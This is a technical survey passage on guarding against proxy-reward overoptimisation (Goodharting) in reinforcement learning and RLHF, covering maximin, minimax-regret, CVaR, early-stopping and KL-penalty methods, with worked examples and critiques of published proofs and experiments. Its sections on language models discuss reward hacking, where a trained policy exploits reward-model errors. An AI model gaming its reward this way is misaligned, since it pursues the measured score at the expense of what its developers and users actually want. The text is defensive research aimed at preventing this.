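The bound on the mean error makes the maximin policy nearly optimal, but it doesn't help the minimax-regret policy. Under this bound, D's true reward could be anything from −2 to 12. Always taking D could forgo 4, if D is worth −2 and C is worth 2, while always taking C could forgo 10, if D is worth 12. Minimax regret therefore puts most of the probability on D, the action with the least data. The resulting regret is 2.86, exactly the maximum the policy guarantees. If the proxy had been right about D, the same policy would have earned 4.14 and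 the maximin policy only 2.15.

The choice between these rules depends on whether a rare action with a very high score is more likely to be good or overestimated. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare argue in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) that in most real tasks it will be overestimated. Bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, and a dataset covers few policies, so a policy whose high estimate comes from sparse data is probably bad.

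They also show why maximising the worst case can keep regret low. Let $f$ be the true objective, $\hat f$ any estimate of it, $x^*$ the best choice and $\hat x$ the choice that maximises the estimate. Then

$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \le \inf_x \big[f(x^*) - \hat f(x)\big] + \sup_x \big[\hat f(x) - f(x)\big].$$

The first term is small if the estimate scores at least one good choice roughly correctly, but the second is small only if the estimate overestimates no choice by much. For the plain proxy on the four actions, the terms are −3 and 7, which sum to the actual regret of 4. If $\hat f$ is instead the worst-case return, it never overestimates, so the second term is at most zero. Regret is then at most the gap between the best policy's true return and its worst-case return. Under the mean-error bound, this gap is $2 - 1.63 = 0.37$ for C, and the maximin policy's actual regret is 0.20.

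The developer can't know this figure beforehand, because it depends on which policy is truly best. If D had been worth 12, the same formula would have allowed a regret of 14. Pessimism therefore performs well compared with good policies that the data cover, but it offers little protection against missing a good policy outside the data.

### Improvement over a baseline

The baseline rule evaluates both policies under the same reward function. A common alternative compares the new policy's worst-case return with the base policy's best-case return. Those two returns can come from different reward functions, so this test is stricter than necessary. Under the mean-error bound, always taking C earns at least 1.63 and the base policy earns at most 0.90, so the stricter test guarantees an improvement of 0.73. The baseline rule gives 0.87, because the base policy takes C 19% of the time and any error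 that lowers C's reward also lowers the base policy's return. The base policy would fail the stricter test even against itself, because its worst case is 0.76 and its best case is 0.90.

*Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) makes this point for a setting where the reward is known but the transition probabilities are uncertain. For instance, a company might have data from its current strategy and an imperfect simulator, and want a new strategy that is certain not to be worse. Earlier methods either adopted the new policy as a whole or returned the old one. Minimising worst-case regret relative to the baseline can combine them, using the new policy in states where the simulator is accurate and the old policy elsewhere.

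The best such policy may have to randomise. In an example by Petrik and colleagues, one action improves on the baseline by 1 under one possible model and by 0 under another, while a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any improvement, but choosing between them with a fair coin guarantees an expected improvement of 0.5.

### What each rule costs to compute

If the transition probabilities are known and linear inequalities describe the uncertainty set, finding the worst case for a fixed policy is a linear program, because the policy's return and its improvement over the base policy are both linear in the reward. Computers can solve linear programs efficiently even when they are large. By linear programming duality, the full search over policies and rewards also becomes one linear program for the maximin rule and another for the baseline rule.

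Petrik and colleagues prove that optimising under the baseline rule becomes NP-hard when the transitions are uncertain, so no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the problem's size. Even finding the worst case for one fixed policy is NP-hard, because the same unknown transitions affect both the policy's return and the baseline's. If the transitions under the baseline are known exactly, the baseline's return is a constant and the problem reduces to a tractable maximin problem.

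Minimax regret is hard to optimise even when only the reward is uncertain. For a fixed policy, the worst case is a reward function paired with a rival policy. The rival's return is a product of these two unknowns, so the search for the worst case can have many local peaks. Regan and Boutilier (2009), in *Regret-Based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, and Xu and Mannor, also in 2009, applied the criterion to decision processes with imprecise rewards. Xu and Mannor proved that finding the minimax-regret policy is NP-hard.

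Regan and Boutilier's algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions and rival policies, then searches for the pair that gives this policy the most regret and adds it to the list. It stops when the search finds no pair that gives more regret than those already on the list. The search uses a binary variable for every state-action pair, so the exact method works only for small problems. Letting these variables take fractional values makes the method much faster, and the average error in minimax regret was well under 10% in their random tests.

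Later authors looked for other ways around the difficulty. Oh and Kim (2012) proposed a different algorithm for the same problem in *A Geometric Traversal Algorithm for Reward-Uncertain MDPs*. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter and colleagues (2020) wrote regret as a sum of per-step losses, the form that step-by-step planning requires. A 2023 version of their paper includes a corrigendum describing an error in the original, so the original results shouldn't be used without it.

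Minimax regret also shows which parts of an unknown reward are worth learning, and this was Regan and Boutilier's main purpose. Their program asks a person whether the reward of some state-action pair exceeds a given number, and each answer halves the interval for that reward. It chooses the pair by multiplying each interval's width by how often the current policy or its worst-case rival visits the pair. In 20 random problems with 50 unknown rewards each, this brought worst-case regret to zero after fewer than 100 questions on average. The intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width, so most of the uncertainty had no bearing on the choice of policy. Always halving the widest interval cut the total width to 15.6% but reduced regret more slowly.

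After the first few questions, the regret-based procedure also achieved a higher worst-case return than the procedures built on maximin. The gain came from better questions, which ruled out more of the rewards that kept the worst-case return low. It can't have come from the minimax-regret policies themselves, since for any fixed set of possible rewards the maximin policy has the highest worst-case return by definition.

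### Probabilities in place of worst cases

All three rules give the least likely member of the set as much influence as the most likely one. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, object that this can make a policy too cautious to be useful. For example, a robot might avoid a new patch of red flooring because it could be lava. A developer who has a probability distribution over reward functions can use less conservative criteria. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning provides such a distribution, the posterior, by updating a prior over reward functions on the demonstrations.

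One softer criterion is a percentile of the return, also known as value at risk. At level $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the highest return that the policy reaches with probability at least 95%. In *Percentile optimization for Markov decision processes with parameter uncertainty*, Delage and Mannor found that some forms of this criterion can be solved efficiently and others are highly intractable. Brown and colleagues note that optimising value at risk under uncertain rewards is NP-hard in general, and that value at risk does not measure how bad the remaining 5% of cases are.

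Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the return over those worst cases:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \max_{\sigma} \Big(\sigma - \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\max(\sigma - X,\, 0)\big]\Big).$$

Suppose the posterior gives one response a 96% chance of being worth 5 and a 4% chance of being worth −100, while another response is certainly worth 0.7. The risky response has a slightly higher mean, 0.8, and its 95% value at risk is 5, because the −100 outcome has less than a 5% chance. Its CVaR is −79, because that outcome makes up four-fifths of the worst 5%, so CVaR is the only one of the three measures that ranks the risky response below the certain one.

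CVaR is still a worst case, but over distributions. It equals the lowest average return obtainable by reweighting the posterior so that no reward function gets more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original weight. At $\alpha = 0.95$ the limit is 20, so the worst-case reweighting raises the 4% chance to 80%. This limits a density ratio between distributions over reward functions, whereas the limits in the previous section applied to distributions over actions.

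The method in Brown and colleagues' paper, known as BROIL, draws a sample of reward functions from the posterior and maximises

$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)],$$

where $\psi$ is either the policy's return or its improvement over the demonstrator, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between average performance and caution. The expression is concave in the occupancy measure, and for a finite sample of rewards it becomes a linear program. A vacuuming robot might justify a large $\lambda$, a self-driving car a small one.

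*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains how optimising for improvement over a demonstrator can produce a policy that outperforms the demonstrator. When a state's value is uncertain under the posterior, visiting it as often as the demonstrator did cancels the risk, because its value then affects both returns equally. When a state is clearly good or bad under the posterior, the policy can visit it more often if it is good, or less often if it is bad, than the demonstrator did.

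BROIL therefore takes a posterior as input instead of an error bound, and its guarantee is only as good as that posterior. If the 4% in the example should have been 30%, the calculated risk is too low. If the posterior excludes the true reward, no choice of $\alpha$ below 1 or of $\lambda$ can make BROIL account for it.

### Minimax regret for language models

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) applies minimax regret to language models and avoids the hardness results by treating each prompt as a separate decision and each complete answer as one action. The number of rivals to consider is then the number of possible answers, which is still astronomical. In a problem with many steps, it would be the number of deterministic policies, which grows exponentially with the number of states.

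Their uncertainty set contains distributions over reward functions, since users differ in what they want. A distribution belongs to the set if, for every prompt, its Wasserstein distance from the learned reward is at most a budget $\delta$. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution into another. Because the learned reward is a single function and return depends only on the average reward, the set for each prompt reduces to all vectors of true rewards for its answers that lie within $\delta$ of the proxy's vector. The algorithm measures distance by the sum of absolute errors, as in the two-response example with a total error of 2.

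For a fixed policy, the worst case has an exact formula. Let $\hat r_i$ be the proxy score of answer $i$ and $\pi_i$ its probability. For any rival, the worst allocation puts the whole budget on the answer where the rival and the policy differ most in probability. The resulting loss is convex in the rival's probabilities, so it is enough to check rivals that always give one answer. The worst-case regret is therefore

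$$\delta + \max_i\big(\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i\big) - \sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j.$$

The answer that attains the maximum has a high proxy score, but the policy gives it too little probability for that score. In the worst case, the answer's true reward exceeds its proxy score by the full $\delta$, and the policy misses most of the benefit.

The policy that minimises this expression follows a water-filling rule. Every answer except the top-scoring one gets the probability

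$$\pi_i = \frac{\max(\hat r_i - t,\, 0)}{\delta},$$

and the top-scoring answer gets the remainder. The threshold $t$ is the lowest value that meets two conditions. The expression on the right, summed over all answers including the top-scoring one, must come to no more than 1, and the answers scoring above $t$ must fall short of the top score by a total of no more than $\delta$. For proxy scores of 1 and 0 and a budget of 2, $t = -0.5$ and the second response gets $0.5/2 = 0.25$, as before. For the four actions and a total error of 7, $t = 1/3$, which produces the policy in the table.

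The policy approaches plain maximisation of the proxy as $\delta$ shrinks, and the uniform distribution over all answers as $\delta$ grows. Wang and colleagues regard the uniform distribution as complete hedging, but a language model that sampled uniformly from all possible strings of text would almost always produce nonsense. The set doesn't depend on the base policy, so a large $\delta$ doesn't bring the policy back to the base policy.

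### Arguments for regret over worst-case return

With the same set, the worst-case return is $\sum_j \pi_j \hat r_j - \delta \max_i \pi_i$, which penalises the most probable answer, however well it scores. Wang and colleagues prove that if the proxy ranks all answers correctly and only the sizes of its scores are wrong, the minimax-regret policy earns at least as much true return as the maximin policy. But with a correct ranking, always giving the top-scoring answer would be optimal, so the theorem covers only cases where hedging is unnecessary. In the four-action example, the ranking is wrong at the top, and under the same kind of bound the maximin policy earns 0.33 and the minimax-regret policy −0.76.

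A second argument concerns coverage. Wang and colleagues bound the regret of both the maximin and minimax-regret policies when the average error under a data distribution is at most $\varepsilon$. The maximin bound is $2\varepsilon$ times the best policy's largest density ratio. The minimax-regret bound replaces that ratio with the largest difference in density ratio between the best policy and any policy that could be optimal for some reward in the set. This difference is small if the policies that could be optimal resemble each other, so Wang and colleagues conclude that the maximin guarantee can be looser.

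The maximin bound can also be tighter than the minimax-regret bound. In the four-action example, $\varepsilon$ is 0.07 and C, the best action, has a density ratio of $1/0.19$, so the maximin bound is 0.74. D is a plausible rival with a density ratio of 100, which raises the minimax-regret bound to 14. Wang and colleagues state these results for policies within a limited distance of the starting policy. That limit could exclude D, in which case it would provide much of the protection.

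### The change to GRPO training

The water-filling formula requires a list of all possible answers, so training must approximate it. Wang and colleagues build on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers, scores them with the reward model, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. It then makes answers whose resulting scores are positive more probable while limiting the size of each update.

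The gradient of the regret objective is the same as for ordinary reward maximisation, except that the answer with the largest $\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i$ gets a bonus of $\delta$. That answer may not be in the sample. The algorithm therefore spreads the bonus smoothly over the answers, in proportion to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat r_i - \delta \pi_i}{\tau}\right),$$

where a lower temperature $\tau$ concentrates it on fewer of them. It estimates the shares from the sampled group, adds the bonuses to the proxy scores, and leaves the rest of GRPO unchanged. The extra computation is negligible. Because the bonus favours high-scoring answers that the policy seldom gives, it works against concentration on a single answer, and nothing in it pulls the policy back towards its starting point.

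In the best-performing version, the budget grows with the KL divergence from the initial policy. The justification is the inequality for light-tailed errors from the previous section, which allows more error as KL divergence rises. The inequality's constants are unknown, so the developers tune the growth rate instead.

The theoretical guarantee no longer holds after these steps. The smoothing alone can change the objective by up to $\tau \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of possible answers. The experiments use $\tau = 2$ and answers of up to 128 tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the maximum change is about 2,900, while the reward gains in the experiments are below 3. The actual change may be far smaller, but only experiments can show whether the method works.

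### How the methods compared

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters, on prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The proxy was a reward model with about 184 million parameters. A separate, larger reward model supplied the gold reward, which stands in for the true reward. The two reward models agreed on 85.7% of 5,000 held-out pairs of answers. They ran each method for 300 updates with five random seeds.

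Besides GRPO, the comparison included the older standard algorithm proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and two ensembles that combine several reward models. BSPO discourages answers unlike those in the data, and InfoRM adds a penalty from a reward model trained to discard irrelevant information. The table shows each method's highest gold reward during training, as a gain over the initial model, with the proxy reward and KL divergence at that point.

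| Method | Peak gold reward | Proxy reward there | KL divergence there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax regret, smooth bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 2.53 | 32 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 | 39 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 | 27 |
| Minimax regret, bonus to one answer | 1.17 | 2.42 | 29 |
| Ensemble, mean minus disagreement | 1.00 | 2.66 | 36 |
| BSPO | 0.96 | 2.83 | 42 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 | 33 |
| InfoRM | 0.87 | 2.90 | 45 |
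| Worst-case return | 0.79 | 2.55 | 33 |

Optimising worst-case return over the unweighted total-error set did worse than taking no precaution. With that set, the penalty falls on the most probable answer regardless of how much data supports it, so the result is weak evidence about pessimism based on coverage, which did best in the four-action example. The worst-case method also had a fixed budget while the winning version had a growing one, so the gap between 0.79 and 1.43 can't be attributed to the choice of criterion alone. The simpler minimax-regret variant, which gives the whole bonus to one sampled answer, scored below both GRPO and PPO.

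The experiments also relied on the gold reward in ways a real developer could not. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the proxy on 20,000 comparisons labelled by the gold model, so its errors came from copying that model imperfectly and included none of the systematic mistakes that human annotators make. They calibrated the error budget by comparing proxy and gold scores, and used gold scores to tune other settings. The peaks are also points on the gold curve, so a developer without that curve wouldn't know when to stop.

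The advantage also depended on the proxy's quality. The methods' results were similar with a larger proxy that agreed with the gold model on 95.2% of pairs. They differed more, and overoptimisation was more severe, with the original proxy before fine-tuning, which agreed on 73.6%. Wang and colleagues set the KL penalty, a common safeguard in RLHF, to zero for every method, so the experiment doesn't show whether the regret bonus would beat ordinary training with that penalty.

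## Stopping optimisation early when the angle between rewards is bounded

With early stopping, the developer trains on the unchanged proxy reward but halts before the true return begins to fall. In the language-model comparison above, researchers could see where each method peaked by measuring the gold reward, but a real developer has no gold reward to measure. Karwowski and colleagues instead derive a stopping point from a bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. The angle is a STARC metric, so the bound covers every policy, and the method needs no separate limit on the distance from a base policy.

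### How ascent turns against the true reward

Only the component of a reward vector parallel to the polytope of occupancy measures affects how policies are ranked. Let $\tilde r$ be this component of the proxy reward and $r$ that of the true reward. The developer needs a bound on the angle between $\tilde r$ and $r$.

Steepest ascent repeatedly moves in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest per unit of distance. Inside the polytope, this direction is $\tilde r$ itself. If the angle between the two rewards is below 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the path reaches a face of the polytope, where the probability of some action in some state is zero and can't fall further. Ascent then continues along the face, following the projection of $\tilde r$ onto it. If this new direction is more than 90 degrees from $r$, the true return falls while the proxy return keeps rising,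 which is how Goodharting begins in this account.

The path may meet many faces of the polytope, and each one can turn it further from the direction of the proxy reward. The proxy return gained per unit of distance, or slope, never increases from one leg of the path to the next. If a later leg were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier leg to the end of the later leg would also be steeper than the earlier leg. The polytope is convex, so it contains that line, and steepest ascent would have followed the line instead. Optimising harder therefore makes a harmful turn more likely.

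Karwowski and colleagues expect most policy optimisation to follow roughly this path because such optimisation resembles gradient ascent. The resemblance is weaker for a neural network, because training takes gradient steps in its parameters rather than in the occupancy measure.

### How often it happens in small environments

To estimate how common Goodharting is, Karwowski and colleagues generated four kinds of environment: grids to cross, grids with a cliff along one edge, environments with random transitions, and branching trees. They varied the size, the discount factor and the share of rewards set to zero. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions and mixed them in different proportions to get ten proxies per run, at increasing distances from the true reward.

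Two methods increased the optimisation pressure. One added a bonus for random behaviour to the reward and gradually shrank the bonus. The other made each action's probability grow exponentially with its value under the optimal policy, and gradually strengthened the preference for high-value actions. Both began near the uniform policy and approximated steepest ascent.

The true return peaked and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments, which supplied 30,400 data points. The rewards were random, and the mixing procedure determined how many proxies were close to the true reward, so this percentage doesn't estimate how often a reward model trained on human comparisons would fail.

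Further tests on random environments loosely fit the geometric account. More distant proxies produced larger drops, but the correlation was only 0.29, so the angle explained about 8% of the variation. The peak tended to come earlier for more distant proxies, with a correlation of −0.34. Drops were slightly larger when later rewards counted for more, and the number of states had no significant effect.

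### Which moves are safe

Suppose the true reward lies within an angle $t$ of the proxy $\tilde r$, and a move from policy $\pi_1$ to policy $\pi_2$ makes an angle $a$ with $\tilde r$. The move then makes an angle of at most $a + t$ with the true reward. If $a + t$ is at most 90 degrees, the true return can't fall.

If $a + t$ exceeds 90 degrees, the move lowers the reward under at least one reward function within the bound. Rotating $\tilde r$ by $t$ directly away from the move gives such a function, because the result is still within $t$ of the proxy but makes an angle of more than 90 degrees with the move. The move is therefore safe for every possible true reward exactly when $a \le 90^\circ - t$.

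The cosine of $a$ is the slope of the move divided by the length of $\tilde r$, and the cosine of $90^\circ - t$ is $\sin t$. This turns the criterion into one that uses only the proxy and the two occupancy measures:

$$\frac{J_{\tilde R}(\pi_2) - J_{\tilde R}(\pi_1)}{\lVert \eta^{\pi_2} - \eta^{\pi_1} \rVert} \;\ge\; \sin(t)\, \lVert \tilde r \rVert.$$

Karwowski and colleagues state the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it holds only up to 90. Beyond 90 degrees, every move lowers the return under some reward in the set, so no move is safe. Yet the formula permits more moves as the angle grows past 90 degrees, because $\sin t$ shrinks again. At 180 degrees, where the set contains every reward function of the given length, it would permit any move that doesn't lower the proxy return.

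### The stopping rule on four actions

The rule is to follow steepest ascent and stop before the first leg whose slope is below $\sin(t)\lVert\tilde r\rVert$. Slopes never increase along this path, so the slopes of all later legs would also be below this threshold. On a less regular path, the rule may stop the optimiser too soon, but every move it allows is still safe.

The pseudocode reverses the comparison by continuing while the slope is *at most* the threshold, which would rule out the safe first leg and allow the unsafe ones. This error remains in the version that Karwowski and colleagues published at the ICLR conference. The pseudocode also uses the length of the whole proxy vector instead of the length of $\tilde r$. Adding a constant to every score changes the whole vector's length but not the ranking of policies.

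As a worked example, take four actions A, B, C and D with proxy scores 0, 1, 2 and 5. The path starts from the uniform policy. Subtracting the mean score gives $\tilde r = (-2, -1, 0, 3)$, whose length is $\sqrt{14} \approx 3.74$. The first leg moves in this direction until A's probability reaches zero. The second moves probability from B and C to D until B's reaches zero, and the third moves probability from C to D.

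| Leg | Probabilities of A, B, C, D at its end | Proxy return at its end | Slope | Angle to proxy | Safe if $t$ is at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0.625 | 3.75 | 3.74 | 0° | 90° |
| Second | 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 4.40 | 2.94 | 38.1° | 51.9° |
| Third | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 5.00 | 2.12 | 55.5° | 34.5° |

Suppose D's true reward is 1.5 and the proxy is right about the other three. The angle between the rewards is then 50.8 degrees. A developer who knows that the angle is at most 51 degrees would take the first two legs and stop at a policy that takes C 20% of the time and D 80%. The true return rises from 1.125 to 1.56 on the first leg and to 1.60 on the second. It would fall to 1.50 on the last leg, so the rule stops at the highest point on the path. The rule doesn't find the best policy, which always takes C and earns 2.

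In the original example, D's true reward was −2 and the angle was 129.2 degrees. With a correct bound, the developer would stay at the uniform policy and earn 0.25. But if the developer applied the formula beyond its range, it would allow the same two legs as before, because the sine of 129.2 degrees equals the sine of 50.8 degrees, and the true return would fall to −1.2.

The stopping rule helps little when a proxy is accurate on common actions but badly wrong on a rare one, because the angle weights every action equally.

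### The maximin policy for an angle bound

The stopping rule chooses only among policies on one path, but Karwowski and colleagues also give an objective for finding the maximin policy among all policies. The uncertainty set contains every reward function within $t$ of the proxy whose component parallel to the polytope has the same length as $\tilde r$. Fixing this length sets the reward's scale, which is otherwise arbitrary. Keeping only the parallel component also fixes the reward's level, and for a single decision this sets the uniform policy's return to zero.

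Let $\eta_\parallel$ be the component of the policy's occupancy measure in the direction of $\tilde r$, and $\eta_\perp$ the length of the remaining component within the polytope's space. The least favourable reward tilts by $t$ away from the occupancy measure, which makes the worst-case return

$$\lVert\tilde r\rVert \big( \eta_\parallel \cos t - \eta_\perp \sin t \big).$$

For $t$ below 90 degrees, dividing by $\cos t$ doesn't change which policy is best. The maximin policy therefore maximises

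$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi) - \tan(t)\, \lVert \tilde r \rVert\, \eta_\perp .$$

The penalty applies only to movement perpendicular to the proxy's direction. Its weight $\tan t$ is 0.18 at 10°, 1 at 45° and 5.7 at 80°. The worst case is a minimum of linear functions, so the objective is concave and any local maximum is also global. If $\eta$ were measured from the base policy's occupancy measure, the objective would become the baseline rule, because the worst case would be the smallest improvement over that policy.

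Karwowski and colleagues claim in a corollary that the stopping rule also finds the policy with the best worst case along its path. The four-action example is a counterexample. At $t = 35.5^\circ$ the rule stops with 20% C and 80% D, which guarantees a return 1.66 above the uniform policy's, while always taking D guarantees 1.73 above it. The rule does not take the third leg because C is slightly better than D under some possible true rewards, so that leg could lower the true return. But under those rewards both policies return more than their guaranteed minimums, and D is still better under the rewards that determine those minimums.

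The rule guarantees that, whichever reward in the set is true, the policy at the stopping point is at least as good as every earlier policy on the path. Many developers need less than this. The criterion applies to any two policies, so a developer can also test the straight line from the starting policy to a finished one. The line from the uniform policy to the policy that always takes D makes an angle of 22.2 degrees with the proxy. Always taking D is therefore at least as good as the uniform policy for any $t$ up to 67.8 degrees, although the last segment of the path to it is safe only up to 34.5 degrees. A developer who wants to improve on the starting policy, and accepts that the true reward may peak and then fall along the way, can use this weaker test and optimise much further.

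### The same bound without any stopping

An angle bound alone doesn't imply that optimisation should stop early. In *Contextual Inverse Optimization*, Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel (2021) study a decision-maker who sees an expert's past choices but not the objective behind them. The choices confine the objective to a set of directions. Besbes and colleagues prove that the decision-maker minimises worst-case regret by taking the smallest circular cone around this set and optimising for its central axis as if it were the true objective. For objectives of length 1 and feasible sets of diameter at most 1, that regret is $\sin t$ if the cone's half-angle $t$ is at most 90 degrees, and 1 beyond that.

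The upper bound has a short geometric proof. Let $d$ be the step from the proxy's best point to the true objective's best point. The proxy can't increase along $d$, so $d$ is at least $90^\circ$ from the proxy and at least $90^\circ - t$ from the true objective. The true gain along $d$ is then at most $\|d\|\cos(90^\circ - t) = \|d\|\sin t$.

This result supports full maximisation under the same kind of bound that makes Karwowski and colleagues stop early. The conclusions differ for two reasons. First, Besbes and colleagues seek low regret relative to the best policy, which doesn't require the true return to rise at every step. Second, they take the worst case over all feasible sets as well as all objectives, so their method can't be tailored to a particular feasible set. For a single known polytope, the minimax-regret policy can be a mixture that hedges between corners.

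### What early stopping cost in the experiments

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule on the same environments and rewards as before, and no run Goodharted. The table gives the percentage of true reward lost by stopping early when the optimiser used the shrinking bonus for random behaviour. The other method gave similar figures. "Path" refers to grids with a random path of zero-penalty squares.

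| Environment | Average loss | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff | 44.5 | 44.4 | 14.4 |
| Path | 41.2 | 36.1 | 62.4 |
| Grid | 28.8 | 21.1 | 20.6 |
| Tree | 20.1 | 9.6 | 48.5 |
| Random transitions | 10.4 | 0.1 | 43.0 |

The average loss over all runs with both methods is about 26%. Karwowski and colleagues call the size of the losses somewhat surprising, but the prevalence test explains much of it. In about four-fifths of the experiments the true return never fell, so stopping early in those could only lose reward. Among runs that did Goodhart, their fitted line implies that stopping early raised the final true return on average only when the drop would otherwise have exceeded about 21% of the available range. Smaller drops were much more common than larger ones.

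The losses were lower for small angles. But the rule had the exact angle between the two rewards, whereas a developer would have only an upper bound. A looser bound raises the threshold and can stop the path sooner. If D were truly worth 3, the angle would be 17.0 degrees, and a developer who knew this would continue to D and earn 3. One who knew only that the angle was below 60 degrees would stop after the first leg and earn 2.5. (If the true angle exceeds the assumed bound, the rule may give no protection at all.)

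Karwowski and colleagues also give an upper bound on the regret at the stopping point. For rewards of length 1, it is the diameter of the polytope minus $\cos t$ times the straight-line distance from the start. They assume in their proof that the true return has grown by at least $\cos t$ times that distance. This is true on the first leg but not always afterwards. In the example where D is worth 1.5, the assumed gain after two legs is 0.61, but the actual gain is 0.475. The proof therefore supports the bound only if the rule stops at the first face.

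Karwowski and colleagues recommend their methods where avoiding Goodharting is essential, since in other cases plain optimisation may earn more.

### Larger problems

The rule requires the distance between successive occupancy measures and the length of $\tilde r$. In a small environment, both can be computed from the transition probabilities using linear algebra. In a larger one, sampled trajectories give only a noisy and resource-intensive estimate of the occupancy measure. The largest random environments in the tests had 512 states and four actions, and the largest grids had 196 squares.

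For language models, the choice of geometry is a problem as well as the computation. If each possible answer is one action, the Euclidean angle gives every string of tokens the same weight. Almost all such strings are nonsense, so the angle mainly measures whether two reward models agree about nonsense, and a path that begins at the uniform policy begins with a policy that almost always produces nonsense.

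Weighting each state-action pair by the base policy's occupancy measure avoids this. The cosine of the angle is then the correlation between the two rewards under the base policy, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* arrives at the corresponding maximin objective. Let $z$ be the proxy, shifted and scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. If the correlation is $\cos t$, the policy should maximise

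$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[z] - \tan(t)\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_\pi[z]^2}.$$

This has the same form as Karwowski and colleagues' objective. The chi-squared divergence is the squared distance from the base policy in the weighted geometry, and subtracting $\mathbb{E}_\pi[z]^2$ leaves only the part perpendicular to the proxy. Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty uses the whole divergence, so it also discourages movement in the proxy's direction.

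Changing the weights lets the rule improve the policy in the original four-action example, where D is truly worth −2 and the unweighted rule could not leave its starting point. The weighted angle is 50.2 degrees. Steepest ascent in the weighted geometry starts from the base policy and multiplies the probabilities of high-scoring actions, so D grows only in proportion to its 1% share. The first leg ends at 48% B, 46% C and 6% D, and raises the true return from 0.76 to 1.28. The next leg is safe only for angles up to 37.1 degrees, so the rule stops after the first.

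In tests on five environments, the robust method achieved higher worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Some of this advantage is expected, because the robust method optimises worst-case return over correlated rewards. It relies on density ratios estimated from samples, and the experiments showed that its robustness depended heavily on the accuracy of those estimates.

Another way to lose less reward by stopping early is to learn more about the reward function when the rule would otherwise stop. In an appendix, Karwowski and colleagues describe an algorithm that optimises the proxy until the next step is unsafe, then runs an expensive evaluation that returns a better proxy and a smaller angle bound. They prove that it reaches the optimal policy under the true reward if repeated evaluations shrink the bound to zero, but they don't test it. In the four-action example with a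 bound of 45 degrees, the algorithm would pause at 20% C and 80% D. Only the choice between C and D would then remain, so a few careful comparisons of the two could settle whether to continue.

Work on language models mostly uses direct signs that training is going wrong, rather than the angle, to decide when to stop. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) stops training Llama2-7B when a detector finds reward hacking. Judged by GPT-4, the resulting model was substantially better than one trained with a standard reward model, and also better than one trained with that reward model and a KL penalty. According to the paper, early stopping did better than the KL penalty because the penalty restricts the policy throughout training, while early stopping leaves it free until the detector finds reward hacking.

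*EvalStop* (2026) works outside the training program, in the scheduler that assigns processors to RLHF jobs, and ends a job when the model's score on a separate evaluation declines. It wrongly stopped 1.5% of healthy jobs in a test on simulated training curves, where the failing curves were calibrated to earlier measurements of overoptimisation. Neither approach needs the occupancy measure or an angle bound. However, both lose the guarantee, because they respond to evidence that training has already gone wrong, and the reliability of that evidence depends on the detector or evaluation that produced it.

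## KL penalties: what they guarantee and where they fail

A KL penalty charges the policy for moving away from the base policy throughout training, so it needs no stopping point. In RLHF its usual purpose, according to Liu and colleagues, is to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's weaknesses. For a single decision with proxy reward $\tilde R$ and base policy $\pi_0$, the penalised objective is

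$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_\pi[\tilde R] - b\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

The penalty subtracts the weight $b$ from the proxy reward for each nat of KL divergence, where a nat is the unit used with natural logarithms. For a language model, a whole answer counts as one action here, and the divergence between answer distributions is the expected sum of the divergences at each token.

### The base policy reweighted

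One identity gives both the solution and the guarantee. Take any function $f$ of the action, and let $\pi_f$ be the base policy with each action's probability multiplied by $e^{f(a)}$ and then rescaled so that the total is 1. Writing out the logarithm in $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_f)$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[f] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln \mathbb{E}_0[e^{f}] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_f).$$

KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only between identical policies. With $f = \tilde R/b$, the left side is the penalised objective divided by $b$, so the best policy is $\pi_f$ itself:

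$$\pi_b(a) = \frac{\pi_0(a)\, e^{\tilde R(a)/b}}{\mathbb{E}_0\big[e^{\tilde R/b}\big]}.$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets this as Bayes' rule, with the base policy as the prior and the exponential of the reward as the evidence.

The same policy has the highest proxy return of any policy whose KL divergence is no greater than its own, so the penalty also limits drift. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) note in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that developers often adjust $b$ during training to hold the divergence near a target. But a limit of 10 nats still allows outputs that made up one in a million of the base policy's answers to make up about 76% of the new policy's.

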